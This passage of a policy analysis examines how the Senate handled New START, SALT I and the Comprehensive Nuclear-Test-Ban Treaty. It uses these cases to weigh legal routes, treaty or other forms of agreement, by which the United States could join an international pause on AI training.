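The treaties in the second pair have more similar terms. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty took five months to negotiate and committed each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. It had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in START I, which was due to expire in 2009. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". He proposed amendments to strengthen it and lost by 50 to 45. He then had little reason to vote against the treaty, because doves preferred a weak treaty to none. Bush conceded almost nothing at home. He pointed to good relations with Russia and to a billion dollars in aid for securing its dismantled weapons.

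New START lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. By some counts the cuts were shallower than Bush's. The treaty's new inspection system gave senators more to examine, though it mostly addressed Kerry's complaint about the earlier treaty.

Republicans argued that the treaty might restrict missile defense and that it ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. They also doubted Obama as a negotiator. Jeff Sessions of Alabama said that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. This is the credibility problem in the model. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, thought Bush could have said "trust us" to the same senators.

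The comparison has the same weakness as Peake's, which is that the parties were further apart by 2010. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators of any party a new reason to distrust it.

### How New START passed

Obama needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator voted, and he concentrated on Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Kyl had led the campaign that defeated the Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and his colleagues more or less left it to him to strike a deal. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010.

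Kyl said early on that his position depended on the budget for the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize those facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, that pledge raised planned spending by $10 billion. In mid-November he added $4.1 billion, which brought the ten-year total to about $85 billion. So the new money came to roughly $14 billion, and the government would probably have spent most of the rest anyway. Obama accepted that the facilities needed work, though he said the sum was more than he would have chosen.

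Kerry, by now chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, put off the committee's vote until after the summer to give Republicans time. On 16 September the committee approved the resolution of ratification by 14 to 4, with three Republicans in favor: Lugar, Johnny Isakson of Georgia and Bob Corker of Tennessee. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, reported from the session that Corker wanted the modernization plan formalized before the full Senate voted. Vice President Biden had sent a letter on the subject the day before.

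Republicans then took the House and gained six Senate seats in the midterms. On 16 November, just after officials had flown out to see Kyl again, he announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new Congress. A Senate aide said the price "just went up".

Obama could wait for the new Senate or try to win without Kyl. Waiting would have required another committee vote and perhaps new hearings, delaying the treaty by six months or more. He would also have needed fourteen Republicans instead of nine, because the Democrats and their two independent allies were about to drop from 58 seats to 53. Obama decided within a day not to wait.

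He had already gathered Republican support from outside the Senate. On 18 November he appeared with Kissinger, the first President Bush's secretary of state James Baker, and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. In early December secretaries of state who had served the last five Republican presidents published an article endorsing the treaty. Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the Senate in its favor, and Robert Gates, the defense secretary, issued a statement just before the debate ended.

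The floor debate began in mid-December. Jim DeMint of South Carolina had threatened to have the whole treaty read aloud to use up time, but Republican leaders dropped the idea. The motion to take up the treaty needed only a majority and passed 66 to 32, with nine Republicans in support. John McCain of Arizona then tried to strike a line in the preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons. The Senate rejected his amendment and every other proposed change to the text.

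The Democrats made concessions in the resolution of ratification, where conditions did not change the treaty's text. They accepted four amendments by voice vote. Two were Kyl's, on speeding up the modernization money and on replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads. In another, McCain, Corker and the independent Joe Lieberman sought assurances that Obama would build all four stages of his planned missile defense. The Senate also asked for talks with Russia on short-range weapons. Obama had already promised the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, in a letter that the treaty would not hold back missile defense.

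On 21 December Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, third in the Republican leadership, announced he would vote yes. Corker, Isakson and three more Republicans followed the same day. Cloture passed by 67 to 28 that night. The final vote on 22 December was 71 to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favor and Kyl, McConnell and McCain against. Three senators, all Republicans, were absent, which lowered the number of votes needed from 67 to 65. According to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010), the treaty was the first on arms control to pass in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress.

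The timing probably decided the outcome. Three of the thirteen, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. If the other ten had voted the same way in January and no newcomer had joined them, the treaty would have had 63 votes.

### What the money bought

Kyl got the spending and amendments meant to win his vote, and still voted no. In the model, the endorser gets the side payment only if the treaty passes, which gives the endorser a reason to help it pass. But Obama kept the offer open after Kyl walked away, and once enough other Republicans were ready to vote for the treaty, Kyl could get the money without voting for it.

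The modernization money does seem to have won over other senators. Alexander told the Senate that he would vote yes in part because the president had committed to an $85 billion ten-year plan to make sure the weapons worked (Congressional Record, *New START Treaty*, 2010). Corker said in the same debate that he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010" (Congressional Record, 2010). On the last day, Isakson praised the conditions for securing missile defense and modernization, which he called the two contentious points (Congressional Record, 2010). This fits the model well, with Corker and Alexander giving the endorsement that Kyl had declined to give. Corker's voting record put him to the right of the pivotal senator, as the model requires.

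These speeches are weaker evidence than they look, because a senator who breaks with the party needs a reason to give voters at home, and weapons spending is a good one for a conservative. Alexander also mentioned inspections and the advice of military leaders. Both he and Corker represented Tennessee, where the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge makes uranium parts for warheads and stood to receive some of the money. If that influenced them, the spending bought their votes in the ordinary way, and other senators could learn less from their support about whether the treaty was safe.

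We can't know how the vote would have gone without the $85 billion. Obama had 58 certain votes and needed seven Republicans on the day. He got thirteen. Lugar and a few others would very likely have voted yes without the money. We can only guess whether three or four more would have joined them, though I think few people who watched Kyl's campaign would have expected it.

Arms control may also be an easy case for this kind of deal. Few organized groups care about it, and in a Pew poll taken just before the vote, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about New START. Kreps and colleagues note that on a subject like trade, where businesses and unions have money at stake, more people would want concessions and the president would have less of an information advantage over them. They suggest climate change may be more like arms control, because it is also technical enough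 for senators to rely on an expert colleague.

### Hawks as peacemakers elsewhere

Evidence from outside the Senate bears on the theory's claim that the public trusts hawks more when they make peace. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), an article in *International Security*, examines whether that advantage depends on a country's political system. He argues that a democratic leader has to persuade voters who know less about the rival, so a hawk's support for a deal is more convincing, while an autocrat can mostly ignore the public, so a dove has the advantage because a dove actually wants the deal.

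He examines two cases, the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and the peace between Israel and Egypt under Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. In both, a hawk leading a democracy dealt with a dove leading an autocracy. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose once he began talking seriously to Moscow. Gorbachev wrote after Reagan's death that what mattered most about Reagan was that Americans trusted him. Many Israelis reasoned that if a man with Begin's views would give up the Sinai Peninsula, there could be no alternative.

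Several of Sadat's foreign ministers resigned during the talks, but he carried on. Gorbachev replaced the old guard in his foreign ministry without much fear for his standing at home.

This supports the credibility problem at the start of the model, but it is a limited test. Both cases have the same pairing of leaders and both ended in peace, so they can't show how often a democratic dove succeeds or a hawk fails. Goldfien acknowledges that his design doesn't track such variation and proposes a study of all rivalries. The polls also have another explanation, since Carter faced the invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan faced Gorbachev. His article is about voters' trust and doesn't examine whether a concession to an expert senator can make up for a dove's lack of credibility, the part of the theory that rests on SALT II and New START.

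### After New START

New START ran for ten years, and the United States and Russia used a clause in it to add five more without a new Senate vote. It expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, and little agreement on what a new treaty would contain.

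The six months passed without one. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides were not talking. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

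On 19 November Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way negotiations on cuts, on the grounds that it has far fewer warheads than either of the other two.

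## The view that an agreement can avoid the two-thirds vote

A president who can't get 67 Senate votes, or won't make the concessions needed to win them, can make an agreement in another form. Presidents already make most agreements this way, and some lawyers and diplomats think it will also work for the large commitments that senators fight over. There are good precedents, but each depended on conditions that an AI pause agreement might not meet.

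### The legal case

The Constitution sets out only one procedure for making international agreements, in the treaty clause, and it requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky 2015) explains why most lawyers accept other procedures too. Article I forbids the states to make any "treaty" with a foreign power but lets them make an "agreement or compact" if Congress consents, which implies that some international agreements are not treaties. Nothing in the treaty clause makes its procedure the only one. Congress and the president also have powers that can support an agreement, such as Congress's power over foreign commerce.

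The same Senate vote can therefore approve an agreement or defeat it, depending on how the president submits it. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement, which went through both houses as a bill, by 61 votes to 38. The disability convention got the same vote in 2012 but failed because Obama had submitted it as a treaty. Bodansky similarly notes that American membership in the League of Nations won a majority in the Senate but not two-thirds, and that Congress might conceivably have approved it by ordinary law. After the Second World War, Congress did use ordinary law to approve the agreements that set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

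Scholars still disagree about how far a congressional-executive agreement can replace a treaty. Some hold that one can do almost anything a treaty can. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that the treaty clause is exclusive. Bodansky thinks the other forms are constitutional beyond serious doubt, at least where the subject falls within the combined powers of Congress and the president. He notes that no court had struck down a congressional-executive agreement when he wrote.

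Other governments have little reason to worry about whether the president followed American procedure. Under international law, an agreement binds the United States even if the president violated the Constitution by joining it, unless the violation was "manifest". Bodansky doubts that anyone could ever show a manifest violation.

| Form | Senate votes needed, if all 100 vote | House | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
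| Treaty | 67 | None, unless it needs a law to carry it out | New START |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Majority | SALT I Interim Agreement |
| Sole executive agreement | None | None | Paris Agreement |
| Political commitment | None | None | Iran deal of 2015 |

### The joint resolution of 1972

The best precedent for limiting major weapons without a treaty is the five-year SALT I Interim Agreement. In June 1972 the Department of State (1972) advised Nixon to send the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution. The department reasoned that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would only fill the gap until the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a fuller treaty.

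The House passed the resolution on 18 August by 329 votes to 7, or 330 to 7 according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972). On 14 September the Senate voted 56 to 35 to add Henry Jackson's amendment on equal numbers, then passed the resolution by 88 to 2. The House accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 to 4, according to Voteview, and Nixon signed it five days later. Congress also used the resolution to endorse parts of a declaration on avoiding military confrontation that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in Moscow. The two governments exchanged notices of acceptance on 3 October, a little over four months after signing the agreement.

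Of the 90 senators who voted on the joint resolution, 88 said yes. The agreement would have passed easily as a treaty, so Nixon was not using the resolution to escape a hostile Senate. Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, praised "bipartisan support in the fullest sense". The Interim Agreement could also take effect only if the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, so 34 senators could have stopped both by voting down the treaty. The case shows that Congress will accept a law in place of a treaty for limits on important weapons when the limits are temporary. It is weak evidence that a president could use a law this way against determined opposition.

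No president has repeated the method for a major nuclear agreement. A study of treaties prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, covering practice up to about 2000, calls the Interim Agreement an exception. Congress has generally chosen ordinary legislation for trade agreements, while the Senate has insisted on treaties for arms control.

### Section 33 and what counts as an armament

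Nixon also had to comply with Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now 22 U.S.C. 2573, which restricts how a president can commit the country to arms limits. Under the current text, no action taken under that act or any other may "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" unless it goes through the treaty process or Congress passes further legislation. Before Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994, the section covered arms limits of any size.

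The section leaves Congress free to approve an arms agreement by ordinary law, as it did in 1972, so a president can satisfy it without 67 votes. It mainly restricts sole executive agreements. A president might argue that the section covers only action taken under a statute, not agreements based solely on the president's constitutional authority. Senators would dispute this, because it would leave the section with very little effect.

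The word "obligate" leaves more room for restraint that isn't legally binding. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases and would eliminate many of them. He asked Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev did within weeks. Bush did not consult or notify the Senate beforehand. In 1982 Ronald Reagan promised to do nothing that would undercut the unratified SALT II treaty, as long as Moscow showed the same restraint. Congress can still block this kind of restraint by denying money for it. In the late 1990s it barred spending on reductions to START II levels until that treaty took effect.

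It is unclear whether limits on AI chips or training runs would fall under section 33. The act defines arms control as covering "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" (U.S. Code) but does not define an armament. A nearby section suggests a narrow reading. It requires agencies to share information about their programs on armaments and implements of war, and separately lists programs involving "technology with potential military application". If armaments already included such technology, Congress would have had little need to list it separately. On that reading, a cap on chips in commercial data centers is not a limit on armaments.

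This reading is much harder to defend if the pause also covers the armed forces. Other governments would probably insist on that, because a military exemption would let each country continue the work in its defense laboratories. The president would also be justifying the pause by saying that the most advanced AI systems are extremely dangerous, which would make it hard to argue that giving them up has no military significance. So section 33 probably applies to a binding agreement that covers military AI, but probably not to one that covers only companies. Courts have not settled the question.

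State Department rules, reproduced in the U.S. Senate study, require officials to weigh eight factors when choosing the form of an agreement. These include whether it carries risks for the whole nation, past practice, the preference of Congress, how long it will last and whether it can take effect without new legislation. For an AI pause, the national risk and past practice in arms control would favor a treaty. A form other than a treaty would be easier to justify for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent one, as it was for the temporary arms agreement of 1972.

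### How the Paris Agreement avoided a vote

Negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could accept it alone. Seven months before the conference, Bodansky judged that a president would be on fairly firm legal ground if the agreement dealt mainly with procedure, could be carried out under existing law and elaborated the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. He thought legally binding limits on emissions, or binding promises of new money, would weigh in favor of seeking approval from the Senate or Congress.

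The Paris Agreement, reached in December 2015, legally requires each country to submit a national target, renew it every five years, report its emissions and accept a review. Countries choose their own targets and are not legally required to meet them. On the last day of the conference, the American delegation noticed a clause saying that developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts, and the conference changed the word to "should" before adopting the text. The change mattered because the Foreign Relations Committee had said in 1992 that it expected any later agreement with binding targets to come back to the Senate. Obama joined in September 2016 without a vote in either house, and planned to cut emissions under existing laws, chiefly the Clean Air Act.

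Wirth (2015) argued that even binding emissions cuts might not need the Senate's consent or a new law, depending on how the agreement was drafted, because parts of Obama's existing climate program could supply the legal authority. Nobody tested the theory, since the Paris targets are not binding.

Bodansky also describes agreements that get their authority from an older treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, member countries can tighten some of the limits, and the new limits bind the United States without another Senate vote. The Senate implicitly accepted this when it approved the protocol. The climate convention gave Obama some support of this kind. A president negotiating an AI pause would have no such treaty to build on, though an early and fairly uncontroversial AI treaty could supply one if it let members adjust its limits later.

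Under the Paris design, the most important promise doesn't bind anyone. This may be tolerable in climate diplomacy, since each country's cuts do some good even if another country falls short. In an AI pause, a country that kept training could pull ahead of countries that had stopped, so those countries would care a great deal about whether the cap was binding.

### The Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 was an unsigned political commitment. Iran accepted close inspection and limits on enriching uranium, and the United States, five other powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. Obama could carry out the American commitments without Congress because existing law already let a president waive the sanctions.

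Congress had still claimed a role two months earlier by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate approved 98 to 1. Bob Corker, who had voted for New START, was its main author. The act required Obama to submit any deal to Congress and to leave the sanctions Congress had imposed in place during a review period, which came to 60 days that summer. Congress could block sanctions relief by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

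The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has had to write its review laws this way since 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that one house could not block executive action on its own. The U.S. Senate study describes several similar older laws, including one under which fishing agreements take effect after 60 days unless Congress passes a resolution against them.

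The review act in effect required opponents of the Iran deal, rather than its supporters, to win two-thirds of the Senate. A treaty needs 67 senators in favor, but the deal could survive with only 34, enough to sustain a veto. Obama did not need his veto. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and 42 voted against, one more than it took to prevent a final vote. The deal went ahead although majorities in both houses opposed it.

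The United States did not stay in the Iran nuclear deal for long. In March 2015, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018. Until then, international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, and Iran began to exceed them about a year after the withdrawal. When Biden looked for a way back, 49 of the 50 Republican senators essentially promised that the next Republican president would leave again, according to Roll Call.

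Other political commitments have lasted for decades. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, and the Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987. In both, governments agree on lists of sensitive goods and control exports of them under their own laws. Neither group's rules are legally binding, but members "often behave as though a real commitment exists", according to the U.S. Senate study. Governments could handle advanced AI chips in the same way, because the United States already restricts exports of them. But such a group would only slow countries that have to buy chips abroad, and it would not limit AI training in the countries that sell them.

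### Rules for companies

Private companies train most of the leading AI systems, so a pause would have to bind them. A president can't do that just by making an agreement. According to Bodansky, an agreement that a president makes alone does not override earlier federal statutes. Obama could rely on the Clean Air Act for the Paris Agreement and on his power to waive sanctions for the Iran nuclear deal, but no existing law plainly lets a president cap the training of AI models inside the United States. Export law is better suited to controlling chips that leave the country than chips used at home.

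A treaty would probably have the same problem. Courts can enforce a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it works as domestic law without further legislation. Otherwise Congress has to pass a law to carry it out, which for a pause would have to cover inspections, penalties and funding for both. A president who chose a treaty would then need 67 senators to approve it, 60 to end debate on the law, and a majority in the House. A single joint resolution could both approve the agreement and set the rules for companies. This is probably the best practical argument for ordinary legislation, and it would hold even if a treaty could get 67 votes.

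Ending debate on a bill takes only seven fewer votes than consenting to a treaty, so a president whose party holds 53 seats would need seven senators from the other party instead of fourteen. The disability convention would have cleared the lower threshold. The Law of the Sea Convention might have too, since only 34 senators had declared their opposition, though others might also have voted no. The Test Ban Treaty, which lacked even a majority, would have failed under either rule.

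But in 2012 the legislative route would have required a House with a Republican majority to pass both the disability convention and the Law of the Sea Convention. This route is weak when the parties vote as blocs, because if the other party controls the House, its leaders can stop a joint resolution by never bringing it to a vote. A treaty needs only the Senate's approval before ratification.

Congress can make it easier to pass a bill approving an agreement. For trade agreements, it has set up procedures that limit debate and rule out amendments, so the final bill needs only a simple majority. It could do the same for an AI agreement, but the law creating the procedure would itself have to meet the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

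Congress can also approve an agreement before anyone has negotiated it. One law that Bodansky cites authorized the secretary of state to make agreements for a "global moratorium" on a method of catching tuna that endangers dolphins. A similar law for AI would let a president negotiate with approval already granted, and other governments would know that they could rely on the American promise. But members would have to vote before seeing the terms, and they would probably do so only if the law tightly limited what the president could accept.

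### Senators who want a treaty

Many senators think major commitments should go to the Senate as treaties even when another form of agreement is available, and they have sometimes prevailed. In the 1970s the Foreign Relations Committee considered a bill that would have let the Senate cut off money for an agreement until the president submitted it as a treaty. The Senate settled for a promise of consultation. In 1990 the State Department leaned toward using an executive agreement to settle the status of a reunited Germany, because the Allied rights to be ended had come from executive agreements. George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, replied that treaties on such matters "absolutely require the participation of the Senate". Bush submitted the agreement as a treaty, and the Senate approved it 98 to 0.

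Jesse Helms, a Republican, pressed the same point about a sea boundary with the Soviet Union. The State Department had considered treating the new line as a variation on the one in the 1867 treaty that ceded Alaska, which would have allowed an executive agreement. The boundary agreement also came to the Senate as a treaty, and it passed by 86 to 6. Helms and Mitchell were both defending the Senate's share of the treaty power, not looking for a way to kill the agreements.

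Congress has also tried to set by law the form an agreement must take. In 1994 it passed a provision that no agreement making substantive changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would bind the country unless it went through the treaty process. Lawmakers passed the provision, which the Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty* quotes, because they expected Clinton to go around the Senate.

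In the latest attempt to require the two-thirds vote, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, introduced the U.S. Senate's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) on 28 January 2026 with 23 Republican co-sponsors. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time that week. Under the bill, any international climate agreement, including Paris, "shall be considered a treaty", and the government could not spend money to carry it out until the Senate had consented by a two-thirds vote. Barrasso accused Democratic administrations of "bypassing Senate approval to unilaterally join costly international climate treaties", according to the News Letter Journal's *Barrasso, 23 senators introduce No Climate Treaties Act* (2026). He said the bill would give the American people the final say on where their taxes go.

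Read literally, the bill would require two-thirds of the Senate to approve any climate agreement, so neither the president alone nor a majority of both houses could do so. A later Congress could still pass a law approving a particular agreement. The bill's ban on spending would restrain a president more directly. The Washington Times (2026) gave the bill an "uphill" chance of passing, and it would need Democratic votes to end debate. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Opponents of an AI pause could easily draft a similar bill for AI agreements.

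Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation defends the two-thirds rule on broader grounds. In *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* (2021), he argues that when a treaty can't attract support from both parties, this is a sign that it lacks the backing of the American people, and that presidents should not sign agreements the Senate is unlikely to approve. A rule that makes presidents look for wide support before they commit the country has some merit. But a senator's vote is weak evidence of public opinion when it may reflect pressure from party activists, as it probably did for several Republicans on the disability convention.

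Senators can also demand a treaty as a way to block an agreement they oppose. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Roll Call that when Republicans demanded a treaty from Biden on Iran, the issue was "really about the desire to kill that". Trump's 2026 deal with Iran had no treaty vote either. The precedents from 1990 show that senators can sincerely want a treaty vote, but those agreements had almost no opponents, so supporters could insist on a vote without risking defeat.

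### Whether treaties last longer

Peake objects more to the weakness of executive agreements than to their legality. He accepts that presidents have a reason to go around a Senate that leaves treaties to languish, and asks whether they should otherwise "do nothing". But he thinks the shift to executive agreements breaks a twentieth-century norm, under which most significant agreements were treaties or had direct input from Congress. He also argues that other governments don't regard executive agreements as full substitutes for treaties, a subject he takes up in Goldsmith, Patja and Peake (2023), in *Treaties and Dysfunctional Diplomacy*.

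A government that gives something up for an American promise has to guess what the next president will do. If 67 senators have voted for the agreement, some of them came from the other party, and that party's next presidential candidate is less likely to campaign against it. If a president joined alone, the other government knows only what that president wants. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said in 2022 that agreements outside the treaty process "are very likely to vanish with the election of a new president". The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, and both departures followed a change of party in the White House.

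But presidents have left treaties in the same way. In December 1978 Carter gave notice that he was ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, with almost no real consultation, although Congress had asked for it in a law passed that year. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the case. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although nearly every senator who voted on them had been in favor. In 2020 Trump also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over Russia. According to Roll Call, his administration did not follow the notice requirements Congress had written into law a year before, and Republicans cheered the withdrawal.

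A two-thirds vote therefore can't keep the country in a treaty. Other governments may still learn something from a large vote about how long the commitment will last, but less as the senators who cast it retire. It is also hard to compare treaties fairly with weaker forms of agreement. Presidents tend to use the weaker forms when the other party opposes an agreement, and a later president of that party would probably have tried to leave many of those agreements whatever their form. The Iran deal, for example, could never have become a treaty, but it might have ended in 2018 even if it had been one.

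Ordinary legislation may have an advantage here. If Congress wrote the rules of an AI pause into a statute, companies would have to obey them until Congress changed the law, even if a president left the international agreement. Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal. A law of December 2023, which grew out of a proposal by Rubio and the Virginia Democrat Tim Kaine, forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Under either kind of law, a president could still enforce the rules of a pause half-heartedly, and other governments might find that harder to detect than a formal withdrawal.

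## Whether the Test Ban Treaty fell to party, to its terms or to its handling

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 in a vote that split largely along party lines, with 44 of the 45 Democrats in favor and 50 of the 54 Republicans against. The Republicans said they were voting on the treaty's terms, and some people who had campaigned for it put much of the blame on the Clinton administration and on themselves. The day before the vote, 62 senators had asked that it not be held.

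### A permanent ban

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small, and has no end date. Its members agreed to set up 321 monitoring stations around the world, and a member that sees signs of a test can ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries, all with some nuclear technology, have ratified it.

The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and had no plans to start again. It maintained its warheads through the stockpile stewardship program, which cost about $4.5 billion a year and relied on inspecting weapons, replacing parts and simulating explosions on computers. Any president could drop the no-testing policy, but ratification would have made it a lasting legal duty.

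In 1995 Clinton set six conditions, or safeguards, for joining a test ban. They committed the government to keep its weapons laboratories strong and to stay ready to test. Under the last, Safeguard F, a president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a warhead the country depended on.

### Two years in committee

Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until Clinton also sent the Kyoto Protocol and some changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

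Helms later denied having neglected the treaty. In the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), he lists 14 hearings over two years at which witnesses had discussed it. Judging by their titles, most were about other subjects, such as the budget, Iraq or Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, found none devoted to the treaty. Daryl Kimball ran a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, so he was not neutral, but he was also one of the administration's sharper critics.

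In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl of Arizona began quietly asking fellow Republicans how they would vote on the treaty. Bower (2008) describes a secretive campaign in *An Invitation to Struggle*, drawing on Terry Deibel's 2002 account in *Foreign Affairs*. Kyl's group avoided senators who might reveal the effort, prepared briefing books and brought in former officials to talk to the undecided. Kyl later said he had 34 votes against the treaty by 14 September, enough to defeat it. Deibel puts the number at 42 by the end of that month.

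The Democrats did not know about this count. On 20 July all 45 of them wrote to Helms asking for hearings, and he refused. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to stand on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and hold up other business until the leadership scheduled the treaty. On 22 September Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and agreed to propose a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They thought it unlikely that the majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi, would respond by calling a quick vote.

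### The short debate

A week later Lott offered to hold a vote on 7 October, after ten hours of debate. The Democrats insisted on more time, and on 1 October they accepted a vote as early as 12 October. Each party's leaders could propose only one amendment. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* puts the agreed debate at 18 hours, and Kimball puts it at 14.

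The Democrats had reasons for taking a bad offer. They had spent months demanding a vote and would have looked foolish if they refused one. If the Senate did not act before the 2000 election season, it would probably not return to the treaty until the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked whether "you want to die with no one knowing who shot you". Some Democrats also thought a defeat would at least help them in the election. Deibel reports that White House staff advised them to refuse the offer.

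The two parties disagreed about whether the Senate had rushed. On the day of the final vote, Lott said that of the recent treaties he had checked, only the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1997, had taken as long on the floor, and that most took 6 or 12 hours. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, responded by putting figures for earlier treaties into the Congressional Record.

| Treaty | Committee hearings | Floor debate |
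|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 8 days | 18 days |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 23 days | 9 days |
| START I | 19 days | 5 days |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 3 days | 14 to 18 hours |

Lott may well have been right about the hours of debate, but most recent treaties had hardly any opponents. The committee stage is a better comparison, because that is where senators normally learn what a treaty does and work out conditions to attach to it. This time the Senate bypassed the committee's report.

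### The failed postponement

Within four days of the agreement, senators in both parties could see that the treaty would lose. Lott said he would put off the vote if Clinton asked for a delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked for the delay in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise. His spokesman said that making it would be telling the world that "we're out of the non-proliferation business until 2001", according to the State Department's International Information Programs.

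On 12 October John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, sent the leaders a letter asking them to leave the treaty to the next Congress. The Congressional Record's *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay* (1999) lists 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats. Dorgan, who had done the most to force the issue, is not among them. Daschle meanwhile offered a pledge not to reschedule the vote "absent unforeseen changes in the international situation", and he and Lott tentatively agreed on it.

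But the Senate had set the vote by unanimous consent, so a single senator could block any change to it. Helms, Kyl and a few others told Lott they would do so. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, said on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that."

The Senate had one last chance to avoid the vote on the treaty. It had turned to a farm spending bill, and Lott needed a simple majority to go back to the treaty. His motion would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had joined the 45 Democrats, but none did. The motion carried by 55 to 45 on 13 October, with the four Republicans who favored the treaty voting with the rest of their party, and the treaty was then defeated.

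That evening the Senate rejected the resolution of ratification, 51 to 48. The four Republicans in favor were John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a Democrat who objected to how the Senate had handled the treaty, voted "present". In the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999), Biden says the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control".

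### The case against the treaty's terms

The opponents' main objection was that the ban would be permanent. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and energy, testified that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline without tests, and that the stewardship program would not be fully working for another ten years. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which found that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to deal with problems after they entered service.

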